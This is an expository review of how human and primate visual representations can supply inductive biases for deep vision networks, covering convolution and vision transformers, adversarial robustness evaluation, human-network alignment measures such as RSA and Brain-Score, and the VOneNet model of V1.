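# Human visual representations as a source of inductive bias for deep networks

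## What inductive bias is, and where networks and people see differently

A deep neural network is a program with many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum to the next layer. To train a network to recognise objects, engineers feed it labelled photographs and adjust the weights after each batch to bring its outputs closer to the labels. This method became dominant in computer vision after 2012, when a network named AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's top five answers included the correct label for 83.6% of the photographs, about ten percentage points more than the runner-up's.

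People still recognise objects in ways that networks have been slow to match. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, noted that humans and animals generalise well from limited data. Serre (2019), in *Deep Learning*, noted that networks are sensitive to small amounts of noise and struggle with images unlike those in training. One line of research tries to close the gap by building into networks what psychologists and neuroscientists know about how people represent objects. This adds an inductive bias, which is anything in a learning system, apart from the training data, that determines how it generalises beyond that data.

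### Why data alone cannot choose

Every learner needs such a bias because many rules can fit the same training data. Suppose the training data are the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the task is to predict the value at 4. The line y = x fits perfectly and gives 4. The curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits perfectly, because the extra term is zero at all three points, but it gives 10. Multiplying the extra term by any other number gives another perfect fit. Most people would answer 4 because they already prefer simple rules, a preference that doesn't come from these three points.

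A network can fit its training images perfectly and still label new images in many different ways. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that with C classes and T test images, all C^T labellings of the test images are compatible with a perfect score on the training set. Ten classes and 100 test images give 10^100 labellings, only one of which is entirely correct. An inductive bias favours some labellings over others, which amounts to an assumption about what the world is like. By the "no free lunch" theorem, which *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) explains, every learning rule does about as well as random guessing in some possible world.

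Ordinary networks already have one inductive bias, a preference for simple functions. The number of possible functions doubles with each extra bit needed to describe them, so a learner with no preference would almost always arrive at a complicated one. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, networks favour a function f in proportion to 2^−K(f), where K(f) is the length of its description, and this roughly cancels the growth. If the preference were slightly weaker, complicated functions would dominate. If it were much stronger, the network would struggle to find a complicated function when the task needs one. But this preference is very general and includes no information about objects, light or space.

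### Convolution and the vision transformer

Convolution builds in more specific assumptions about images. A filter is a small grid of weights, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, that responds strongly to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The network slides the filter across the whole image and records how strongly the pattern appears at each position. This assumes locality, meaning that nearby pixels belong together. It also assumes translation equivariance, meaning that when an object moves across the image, the filter's response moves with it, so the network need not learn the same edge again for every position. These assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, while a unit connected separately to every value in a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528.

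Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues removed most of this structure in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, 196 of them if the patches are 16 pixels wide and the image is 224. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second list to mark the patch's position. In every layer, self-attention updates each patch with a weighted average over all the patches, with weights that depend on their content, so any patch can draw on any other from the first layer. At the start of training, the position lists carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from the images.

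On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, the vision transformer scored a few percentage points below ResNets (a standard family of convolutional networks) of comparable size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million images. One transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used a similar amount of computation with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

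The transformer learned similar position lists for neighbouring patches, and some parts of its early layers drew only on nearby patches, much as a convolution does. So with enough images, the network learned some locality by itself. Adding convolutional layers in front of the transformer helped small models slightly and made no difference to large ones. Designers have since both restored and removed structure. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) contrasts the Swin Transformer, which puts locality back, with designs that remove even more structure and do better on larger datasets. The argument that enough data makes built-in structure unnecessary draws on results like these, but the right bias is still useful when there are only a million images, or a thousand.

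### Representations and the ventral stream

Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, which are the activities of its units. If two images produce similar lists, the network treats them as similar. Units typically respond to edges and blobs of colour in early layers, and to faces or whole animals in later ones. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths stress in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)* that networks learn these representations to meet a training goal such as classification, and that the representations need not have been designed to resemble human perception. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a network and a person, treat the same images as similar or different. The term does not refer to shared goals or values.

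The ventral stream is the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates. It runs from V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges in a small part of the visual field, through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to complex shapes and tolerate changes in position and size. Convolutional networks descend from models of this pathway. As Serre recounts, neuroscientists approximated its gradual increase in complexity and tolerance by alternating convolution with pooling, which summarises a small neighbourhood by its average or maximum. Convolution applies identical filters at every position, which the neuroscience blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (xcorr, 2021) describes as a crude approximation of how visual cortex is laid out.

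Architecture contributes to a network's inductive bias before any learning takes place. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), a convolutional network with random weights matched human V1 recordings better than the same network after ordinary training, even though it classified only 10% of test images correctly and the trained network classified 75%. The correlation was tiny (0.053), so the result tells us little about how well either network models V1. But it does show that resembling a brain area is different from being good at the task.

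### Adversarial examples

The most striking difference between networks and people concerns changes that people barely notice. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, within a fixed budget, so that a network misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, write the attack as a search. Let g be the network, x an image that it classifies correctly, and c the correct class. The attacker looks for an image z that solves

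maximise L(g(z), c) subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε

where L is a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer, and d measures how far z is from x. The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Most often d is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ε of 8/255 then allows each value to move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent. The attacker uses the gradient to find the pixel changes that raise the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back inside the budget if needed, and repeats. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

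Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. Standard training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the training images. Adversarial training solves

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ within ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where y is the correct label and δ the alteration. The inner step attacks the current network, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. The defence works, but at a price. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a well-known network of this kind classified 87% of ordinary images correctly and 44% of attacked ones at a budget of 8/255. Training against one measure of distance also gives only limited protection against attacks that use another.

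Other defences have often seemed more effective than they were. The usual attack needs a useful gradient to find adversarial examples, and a defence can spoil the gradient without removing the examples, which is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three causes: operations that have no proper gradient, randomness in the network or its input, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of the nine defences they examined from one leading conference, seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

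Their warning signs are easy to check: attacks that use no gradient beat attacks that do, many small steps do worse than one, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. The second cause, randomness, is especially worth checking for in brain-inspired networks, because real neurons are noisy and a faithful copy may be too.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, runs four attacks and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. The first follows the gradient of the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero and the attack stalls. A defender can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. The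 second attack therefore uses a ratio of differences between scores, so the constant cancels out. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and doesn't use gradients.

Individual cases show why several attacks are needed. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% robust accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. On another network, FAB failed on every image, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. Across 49 defended networks without randomness, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 the drop exceeded ten points. AutoAttack became the measure on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).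 A good score means only that AutoAttack's four attacks failed, and Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test.

### Compression, forgetting and learning without labels

Compression means storing the same content in fewer numbers, whether the content is an image, a representation or the weights of a network. It has long been linked to generalisation. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) sets out the minimum description length principle, under which the best hypothesis is the one that compresses the data most, because a learner can compress data only by finding regularities in them. Compression that loses detail also needs a rule for which detail to drop, and human vision is one possible source of that rule.

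A genome has to pass on useful wiring in a very compact form. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* found that networks initialised with weights decoded from an artificial genome started out better than randomly initialised ones but then improved along the same path. A bias may improve a network's starting performance without speeding up its learning, or the reverse.

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. Suppose a network can tell ten kinds of bird apart, and engineers then train it only on ten kinds of car. Both skills depend on the same weights, and each update changes those weights to reduce the error on cars without accounting for the rising error on birds. Training on birds and cars together avoids the forgetting, but it requires keeping all the old images and training on them again. Continual learning aims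 to teach a network a sequence of tasks while keeping its performance on the earlier ones. People do this without much effort, and don't forget what a robin looks like after learning to recognise cars.

The last difference is that people learn mostly without labels. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled data by predicting or matching parts or versions of the data, for instance by colouring a grey photograph, filling a hole in it or reassembling its shuffled pieces. In 2019 Serre found the results of learning without labels unconvincing. A year later Dosovitskiy and colleagues hid patches of images and trained a vision transformer to predict them. It reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, two points better than a network trained from scratch and four points worse than one first trained on labels. The choice of training task matters because it affects which information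 the network keeps. For example, a network trained to restore colour has to keep information about colour.

### Brains as a guide to better biases

In *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019) argued that if two learners are given identical training data, any difference in how they generalise must come from features of the learners themselves, such as architecture and learning rule. The joint effect of those features is the inductive bias. Brains generalise across drastic changes in their input, whereas artificial networks have rather unspecific biases and often rely on patterns that hold only in the training set. Sinz and colleagues suggested that neuroscience can narrow the search for better biases by supplying useful constraints on a network's representations and architecture.

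Convolution is the best precedent for taking inductive bias from human vision. The weak point is the assumption that people and networks learn from identical data, because no person and network have ever had the same training. An adult has had years of continuous, moving visual experience, and a visual system shaped by evolution. Some of the human advantage may come from that visual experience, and copying the brain's structure would not transfer that part.

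A designer can introduce a bias in three places. The first is the architecture, as with convolution.

The second is the training images. Although the definition of inductive bias sets the data apart, a designer who alters images on purpose adds an assumption that the original photographs did not contain. For this reason, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts data augmentation, the practice of adding distorted copies of the training images, as a source of bias. For example, rotating a picture of a dog and keeping the label "dog" teaches the network that rotation does not matter. Altering the training images can also raise a network's shape bias, the share of its choices that follow shape when an image's shape and texture point to different objects.

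The third place is the training targets, the outputs a network is trained to produce. Distillation works this way by training one network to reproduce the outputs or similarity structure of another, called the teacher. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes a vision transformer trained partly on the outputs of a convolutional network with 84 million weights. The transformer had no convolutions, so it could benefit from the teacher's locality only through the targets. Human judgments or brain recordings can replace the teacher's outputs as targets.

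Two networks often differ in architecture, training recipe and type of training image all at once, which makes it hard to attribute a result to any one of them. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), a study from Meta, addressed this by training a family of self-supervised vision transformers in which these factors varied separately, then comparing each model with recordings of human brain activity.

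## Measuring how people represent objects and how closely networks match

To compare how a network and a person represent objects, researchers must measure both. A program can easily save the activations of any layer in the network. Researchers can't read a person's representations directly, so psychologists infer them from the choices people make, and neuroscientists study them through recordings of brain activity.

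### The THINGS images and the odd-one-out task

Much of the recent work uses THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, released 4.70 million judgments about these objects, collected online from 12,340 people. Each judgment comes from an odd-one-out task, in which a person looks at three photographs without captions and picks the one least similar to the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair.

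The third photograph changes which properties are relevant. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato, a glass of milk and a table, where the tomato and milk belong together as food. If wine replaces the table, people may pair the milk with the wine instead. The probability that people will pair two objects, averaged over many third objects, is a measure of the two objects' similarity. The task also avoids rating scales, which different people use differently.

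The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. The 4.7 million answers cover less than 0.5% of them, so researchers need a model to predict the rest.

### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues gave every object a list of numbers, one for each of several dimensions, and required every number to be zero or more. The similarity of objects i and j is the sum, over all dimensions f, of the products of their numbers:

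S(i, j) = Σ x(i, f) · x(j, f)

Two objects are therefore similar if both have high numbers on the same dimensions. The model turns similarities into choices with an exponential. For objects i, j and k, the probability that a person pairs i with j is

exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)]

Suppose the similarities are 2 for beetle and bison, 1 for beetle and abacus, and 0 for bison and abacus. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the model predicts that people will pair the beetle with the bison about 67% of the time.

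A program then adjusts the numbers to make the observed choices as probable as possible, while a penalty on their total size pushes most of them to zero. Because no number can be negative, one dimension can't cancel another, and each number can be read as the degree to which an object has some property. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions, and the penalty left 49. A typical object had non-zero values on only 14 of them.

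Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, developed these 49 "core dimensions" further. Some describe appearance, such as being colourful, and others describe meaning, such as being related to animals. The dimensions came out of the choices rather than being set in advance, and people named them afterwards.

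To test the dimensions, Zheng and colleagues collected answers for every possible triplet of 48 objects. They refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of those objects, so the training data included no direct comparisons between them. The model's predicted similarities still correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. The best of several word representations built from large text collections reached 0.39.

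There is good evidence that people use properties like these, but the exact number of dimensions is uncertain. Increasing the number of judgments from 1.46 million to 4.70 million raised the count from 49 to 66, partly because mixed dimensions split, as when plant-related and green became separate. Refitting the smaller set from 11 other random starting points gave between 47 and 50 dimensions, of which about 39 had a close match in any other run.

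### The noise ceiling

The 49-dimension model predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets, close to the noise ceiling of 67.3%. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given how much people's answers, or repeated recordings, vary. Zheng and colleagues estimated it by showing each triplet in a set to at least 20 people and calculating how often a guess of the majority answer would be right. Random guessing would score 33.3%, so the model covered about nine tenths of the distance between random guessing and the ceiling.

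Avitan and Golan (2025) estimated the ceiling more strictly in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using 30 people's answers to 1,000 triplets. They compared each person's answers with the majority vote of the other 29, and the two matched 67.8% of the time.

Both figures pool answers from many people. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice, the answers matched 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answer. Still, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that people disagree partly because they differ in fairly stable ways, and not only because of noise. A network at the crowd's ceiling could predict any one person's choices much less accurately than is possible.

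### Representational similarity analysis on four objects

A network layer may have 4,096 units and a brain recording 168 electrode sites, and no unit corresponds to any particular site. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing the distances between images rather than the units themselves. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it to neuroscience in 2008.

With four photographs, of a dog, a lizard, a leaf and a bus, the first step is to measure how dissimilar people find the two images in each pair. If people pair the dog with the lizard in 75% of the triplets that contain both, the dissimilarity is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Doing this for every pair gives six numbers, which researchers usually arrange in a grid called a representational dissimilarity matrix.

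The second step does the same for the network. In a simplified example, a layer has two units, one that responds to green and one that responds to fine texture such as fur, scales or veins. Their activities are (1, 4) for the dog, (6, 5) for the lizard, (7, 4) for the leaf and (1, 0) for the bus. The lizard is therefore much closer to the leaf, at a distance of √(1² + 1²) = 1.4, than to the dog, at √(5² + 1²) = 5.1.

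The third step is to rank the pairs from most to least alike, once for people and once for the network, and compare the two rankings. Ranks are useful because the human numbers run from 0 to 1, while the network's distances have no fixed limit.

| Pair | People: dissimilarity | People: rank | Network: distance | Network: rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, lizard | 0.25 | 1 | 5.1 | 3 | 4 |
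| lizard, leaf | 0.60 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| dog, leaf | 0.70 | 3 | 6.0 | 4 | 1 |
| dog, bus | 0.75 | 4 | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |
| leaf, bus | 0.82 | 5 | 7.2 | 6 | 1 |
| lizard, bus | 0.88 | 6 | 7.1 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12. With n = 6 pairs, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 12 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66

A score of 1 would mean the same order throughout, and 0 would mean no relation. The procedure is the same for all 1,854 THINGS objects, which form 1,717,731 pairs.

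RSA in this form has no fitted parameters, so a high score can't come from adjusting the network until it matches. But a single score doesn't show what kind of error the network makes. A second network could match people on the dog, the lizard and the leaf, but rank lizard and bus as the third most similar pair, which moves the next three pairs down one place each. Its squared differences would also add up to 12, so it would also score 0.66, even though its mistake has nothing to do with colour.

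RSA can also miss a property that is present. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, simulated data from known properties and tried to detect each one. RSA compares a single property, such as being an animal, with a similarity matrix shaped by all the properties, so it often missed those that contributed little. When they first split the matrix into dimensions and tested each one separately, they could detect the properties at much higher noise levels.

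### Error consistency

Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed in 2020, compares observers by their mistakes instead of by distances. Two observers can both classify 80% of images correctly but fail on completely different ones, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

The measure counts how often both observers are right or both are wrong, and subtracts the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance:

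κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 80% of images, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose both are right on 70 of 100 images and both are wrong on 10. The observed agreement is 0.80, so κ = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. If they had failed on the same 20 images, κ would be 1.

Like RSA, this measure needs no fitting, and it works on behavioural data that anyone can collect. But it needs enough errors to compare, and the two observers must have similar accuracies. An observer who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 80% of the time can't reach a κ above about 0.35, even if the first misses only images that the second also misses. A low score can therefore reflect a difference in skill as well as in strategy.

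### Predicting neurons: Brain-Score

Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well their features predict recorded neural activity along the ventral stream and how well their behaviour matches that of primates. It grew out of a proposal by Schrimpf and colleagues for "integrative benchmarking", in which one model must account for many experiments.

For the neural part, researchers show a monkey a set of images, many times each, and average the responses at every recording site. They feed the same images to a network and save the activities of one layer. For each site, they use most of the images to fit a weighted sum of the layer's units to the recorded responses, usually with a penalty on large weights, and test the fit on the rest. They then divide the correlation between prediction and recording by the noise ceiling, which measures how consistent the recordings are.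 If the raw correlation is 0.60 and the noise ceiling is 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.75. Squaring it gives 56% of the explainable variance.

Yamins and colleagues used this kind of regression on monkey V1, V4 and IT, and the best combination of network units explained more than 54% of the variance in the responses, according to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* (2023). The review also describes a harder test, which a network that merely fitted old recordings would be unlikely to pass. Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design texture-like images for particular sites in V4, and these images drove firing rates 39% above the highest rate for natural images.

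Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue for predictive mappings over RSA because a good mechanistic model of the brain should predict the firing rates of actual neurons, whereas RSA compares only summary statistics. However, researchers often test these mappings on images from the same domain as those used for fitting, such as photographs of natural objects. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) points out that a good score on such a test does not establish that the model predicts responses to other kinds of image.

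### Running the prediction in reverse

In a 2026 study, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada tested whether recorded neurons predict a network's units as well as the units predict the neurons, as they should if the network works like the brain. They used 1,320 natural photographs and realistic synthetic images of objects such as bears, cars and chairs, and 300 altered images showing the same objects as outlines, drawings or artistic variations.

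SciTechDaily reported that the networks predicted neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features less well. The imbalance did not appear when Muzellec and Kar compared neurons from one brain with neurons from another. The features that aligned with the brain also predicted human behaviour better.

Ordinary regression can't expose this problem because it gives near-zero weights to units that don't help predict a neuron, so a network's score doesn't drop if it contains thousands of features with no counterpart in the brain. Electrodes sample very few neurons, though, so the missing features might exist in cells that nobody recorded. The comparison between brains makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two small samples from the same area could miss the same features.

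*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) tests whether the imbalance depends on how a network spreads its activity over dimensions. They trained a ResNet without labels, adding a penalty that concentrated one layer's variation in fewer dimensions, and compared it with recordings from 168 sites in monkey IT that they had not used in training. Reverse predictivity, the share of variance in the network's units that the neurons explained, rose from 12% to 29%.

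As the network became easier to predict from neurons (reverse predictivity, R), it became worse at predicting them (forward predictivity, F). An index that combines the two, 2FR/(F + R), rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss in F modest, but those figures imply that F fell from very roughly 60% to a little over 30%. The network became easier to predict partly because it had become simpler. A very simple network could score well on R alone, so R is best read alongside F.

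### When flexible fitting picks the wrong network

Fitting weights also makes it harder to choose between networks. A common way to improve a network's predictions is to multiply its features by a matrix of weights fitted to people's choices, which takes about 4.2 million weights for a layer with 2,048 units. When Avitan and Golan did this with the THINGS judgments for 20 networks with different architectures and training tasks, several came close to the noise ceiling, and no single one was significantly better than the rest.

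They then ran a model recovery test, which checks whether an analysis can find the right answer when the right answer is known:

1. Fit each of the 20 networks to the human judgments, and adjust its randomness until its answers vary as much as people's do.
2. Choose one network and generate artificial judgments from it.
3. Fit all 20 networks to the artificial judgments from scratch.
4. Check whether the network that generated the judgments predicts new ones best.

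Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The analysis found it in fewer than 20% of runs with a few thousand triplets, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million. With ten more networks in the comparison, accuracy levelled off near 70%. The errors were also systematic. The analysis repeatedly chose one network, a ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained on captioned images, as the best match for data that other networks had produced.

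Giving every network the same number of weights did not help. Mistakes were more common when fitting had greatly changed the distances between images in a network's representation, and when the fitted features spread over many dimensions. Fitting can therefore erase the differences between networks that a comparison is supposed to find.

There is still a good case for fitting, because even a network that processes images much as people do is unlikely to weight every feature exactly as they do, and people differ among themselves. Without fitting, the 20 networks' predictions were much less accurate, although the correct network was easier to identify. The test covered only one behavioural task, and Avitan and Golan caution that it can't show how severe the problem is for neural recordings.

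One remedy is to limit the fitting. Thobani and colleagues propose allowing only the kind of mapping that researchers need to match one animal's brain to another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather and colleagues, 2025) sets a related standard, that a network's activity should differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's. A second remedy is to use different images. In their review *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*, Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte recommend images for which competing models make different predictions, since an image for which they all make the same prediction can't show which model is better.

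### Which dimensions networks share with people

An overall score doesn't tell an engineer what to change. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for specific differences between a network and people by treating the network as a participant. They simulated the odd-one-out choices of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on 20 million triplets of THINGS images. They fitted these choices and the human ones with the same method, and obtained 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

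RSA gave a correlation of 0.55 between the human and network representations. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the other pairs. Even well-matched dimensions differed. On an animal dimension, people's values were consistently high for animals, while the network's were very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and natural objects. The network also had dimensions for round, boxy and tube-like shapes, although many networks rely on texture when an image's shape and texture conflict.

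Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classified each dimension as visual, semantic (to do with meaning), mixed or unclear. Human dimensions were mostly semantic, while those of VGG-16 and four other networks were much more often visual or mixed. The difference was smaller for CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. People and VGG-16 also often chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions, so agreement in behaviour is weak evidence of a shared representation.

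This doesn't prove that people recognise objects by meaning, because judging similarity gives them time to think about what things are for. Mahner and colleagues note that rapid recognition in people may rely on visual properties, much as the network does.

Specific perceptual effects offer another way to locate differences. In the Thatcher effect, a face whose eyes and mouth have been turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright and normal when the whole face is inverted. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, restated this as a comparison of distances. If d is the distance between the normal and the altered face, the effect exists when

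(d upright − d inverted) / (d upright + d inverted)

is greater than zero. A network with random weights showed no effect, one trained on objects showed it only in its middle layers, and one trained on faces showed it strongly to the end. The effect therefore depends on what a network learns from. Networks trained on objects did not reproduce human-like processing of three-dimensional shape, occlusion or the natural parts of objects. The global advantage effect, people's tendency to take in the overall form before the details, was present with random weights and gone after training. In that case the architecture supplied a human-like bias and the training task removed it.

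*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 vision networks and scored each dimension of their object representations by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks. The dimensions shared by most networks mainly represented object concepts, while raters could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones. Networks with more shared dimensions better predicted both monkey IT recordings (a correlation of 0.74 across networks) and human odd-one-out choices (0.76).

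Architecture, size, accuracy and the amount of training data did not explain which networks had more shared dimensions. In one family of 25 networks that differed only in their training task, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more shared dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. Without any fitting, the shared half of each network's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the other half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for chance and a ceiling of about 68%.

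## Building parts of the eye and early visual cortex into a network

The most direct way to give a network a human-like bias is to build it into the architecture. Convolution copies the general layout of visual cortex, but training still determines what the filters respond to. VOneNet goes further by fixing the first stage of a network to match measurements of neurons in monkey V1.

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in monkey V1. Networks whose features better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more accurate under very weak adversarial attacks (a correlation of 0.85). The three adversarially trained networks predicted the responses better than any of the others. Features like those in V1 might protect a network, or training for robustness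 might produce such features as a side effect. Dapello and colleagues tested the first possibility by building a model of V1 into a network and then training it normally.

### How VOneNet's front end works

VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a model of V1, which processes the image in three steps.

The first step applies 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. For vertical stripes, its weights are

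w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2s²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

where s sets the size of the patch, f how closely the stripes are packed, and φ where they begin. Rotating the patch gives other orientations. The filter responds strongly wherever the image contains edges or texture of a matching angle and width. Dapello and colleagues drew the orientation, stripe width, size and shape of each filter at random from the distributions that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys, and then froze them.

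The second step imitates two kinds of V1 neuron. Half the channels act as simple cells, which output a filter's response if it is positive and zero otherwise. Simple cells are sensitive to exact position: if a filter's response to stripes is r·cos θ, where θ measures how far the stripes have shifted, a shift of a quarter of a cycle takes the response from r to 0. The other half act as complex cells, which combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. The two responses are r·cos θ and r·sin θ, and their squares add up to r² whatever the shift. A complex cell therefore detects stripes of a certain angle and width regardless of their exact position.

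The third step adds noise. A real neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same image appears, and in awake monkeys the variance of that number roughly equals its mean. The front end rescales its activities to match those of V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, then gives each unit random noise with a variance equal to its activity. An average neuron fires 0.324 spikes in that time, so the noise on a typical unit has a standard deviation of √0.324 = 0.57, which is larger than the signal. Later layers can extract reliable information only by combining many of the front end's 1.6 million units. The noise is present during training and use.

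After the front end, one layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the next block expects, and the rest is a standard network trained on ImageNet labels. Dapello and colleagues built three versions, based on ResNet-50, AlexNet and CORnet-S, a compact network modelled on the ventral stream.

### The results of 2020

Dapello and colleagues attacked the networks with projected gradient descent in a white-box setting, meaning that the attacker knows all the network's weights. They capped the change to any single pixel value at levels from 0.25/255 to 1/255, and also ran attacks limited by two other measures of distance. The table gives the percentage of images that each version of ResNet-50 classified correctly. The corrupted images come from a benchmark of 15 distortions, such as blur, noise and fog.

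| Network | Ordinary images | Attacked images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| VOneNet version | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Training with added noise and stylised images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |

VOneNet's accuracy rose by almost 35 points on attacked images and fell by four on ordinary ones. Adversarial training gave similar protection but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 13 points. The comparison favoured VOneNet, though, because the adversarially trained network had been trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, while the test attacks used at most 1/255. Dapello and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training remains the strongest defence against the kind of attack used in training.

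They then removed or changed one part of the front end at a time and retrained the network. Removing the noise lowered accuracy on attacked images by 30.6 points, leaving the network only about four points above the standard ResNet-50. Removing complex cells lowered it by 4.5 points. Removing simple cells did the most damage on corrupted images, where accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Replacing the measured distributions of filter properties with uniform ones, within the biological range, made almost no difference. This suggests that the exact proportions found in monkeys don't matter, though the range of V1 filters may.

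Noise alone does not explain the gain either. A standard ResNet-50 with the same noise after its first block gained less than half as much as the full VOneNet. When Dapello and colleagues trained VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off for the attack, more than half of the improvement remained. They concluded that noise during training makes the later layers learn more robust representations. The versions with and without noise predicted V1 neurons about equally well, so V1 prediction can't explain the large difference in their robustness.

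### Doubts about masked gradients

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared how human-like and how robust the models in the Brain-Score library are. They excluded all seven VOne models because AutoAttack could not run on them, which left 144 models. They attributed the failure to altered or masked gradients, and suggested that earlier results could have overestimated the VOne models' robustness.

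This is a reasonable suspicion, since randomness is one of the three causes of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified, and an attack that fails because gradients are masked doesn't measure robustness. Because the noise makes any single gradient unreliable, Dapello and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at every step of the attack. They also checked for signs of masking. Accuracy fell steadily to 0% as the attack budget grew, and attacks with more steps did more damage, as they should if the gradients are useful.

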